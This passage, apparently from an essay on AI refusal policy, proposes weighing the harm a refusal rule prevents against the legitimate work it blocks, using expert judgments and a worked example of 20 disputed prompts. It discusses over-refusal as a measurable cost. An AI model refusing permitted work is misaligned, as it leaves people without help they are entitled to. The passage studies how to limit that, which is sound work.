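Choosing the rule requires a different test, in which the developer considers both the harm the rule prevents and the work it blocks. Experts can estimate how much a refused answer would have helped an attacker, and researchers can report which work the refusals stopped. Disagreement among the experts shows which parts of the rule competent people would dispute. Wintermute and colleagues add that a consumer assistant and a restricted service for verified scientists need not meet the same standard, so one company may reasonably choose two rules.

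A company can collect evidence for both tests by asking the same experts whether the policy requires a refusal for each prompt and whether it should. Suppose the experts agree on what the policy requires for 15 of the 20 disputed prompts. The company can score its models on those 15 along with the 80 settled ones, and use the experts' views on what the policy should require when it next reviews the policy. The experts disagree about what the policy requires for the other five, so the company has to rewrite the policy before it can fairly mark any model wrong on them.
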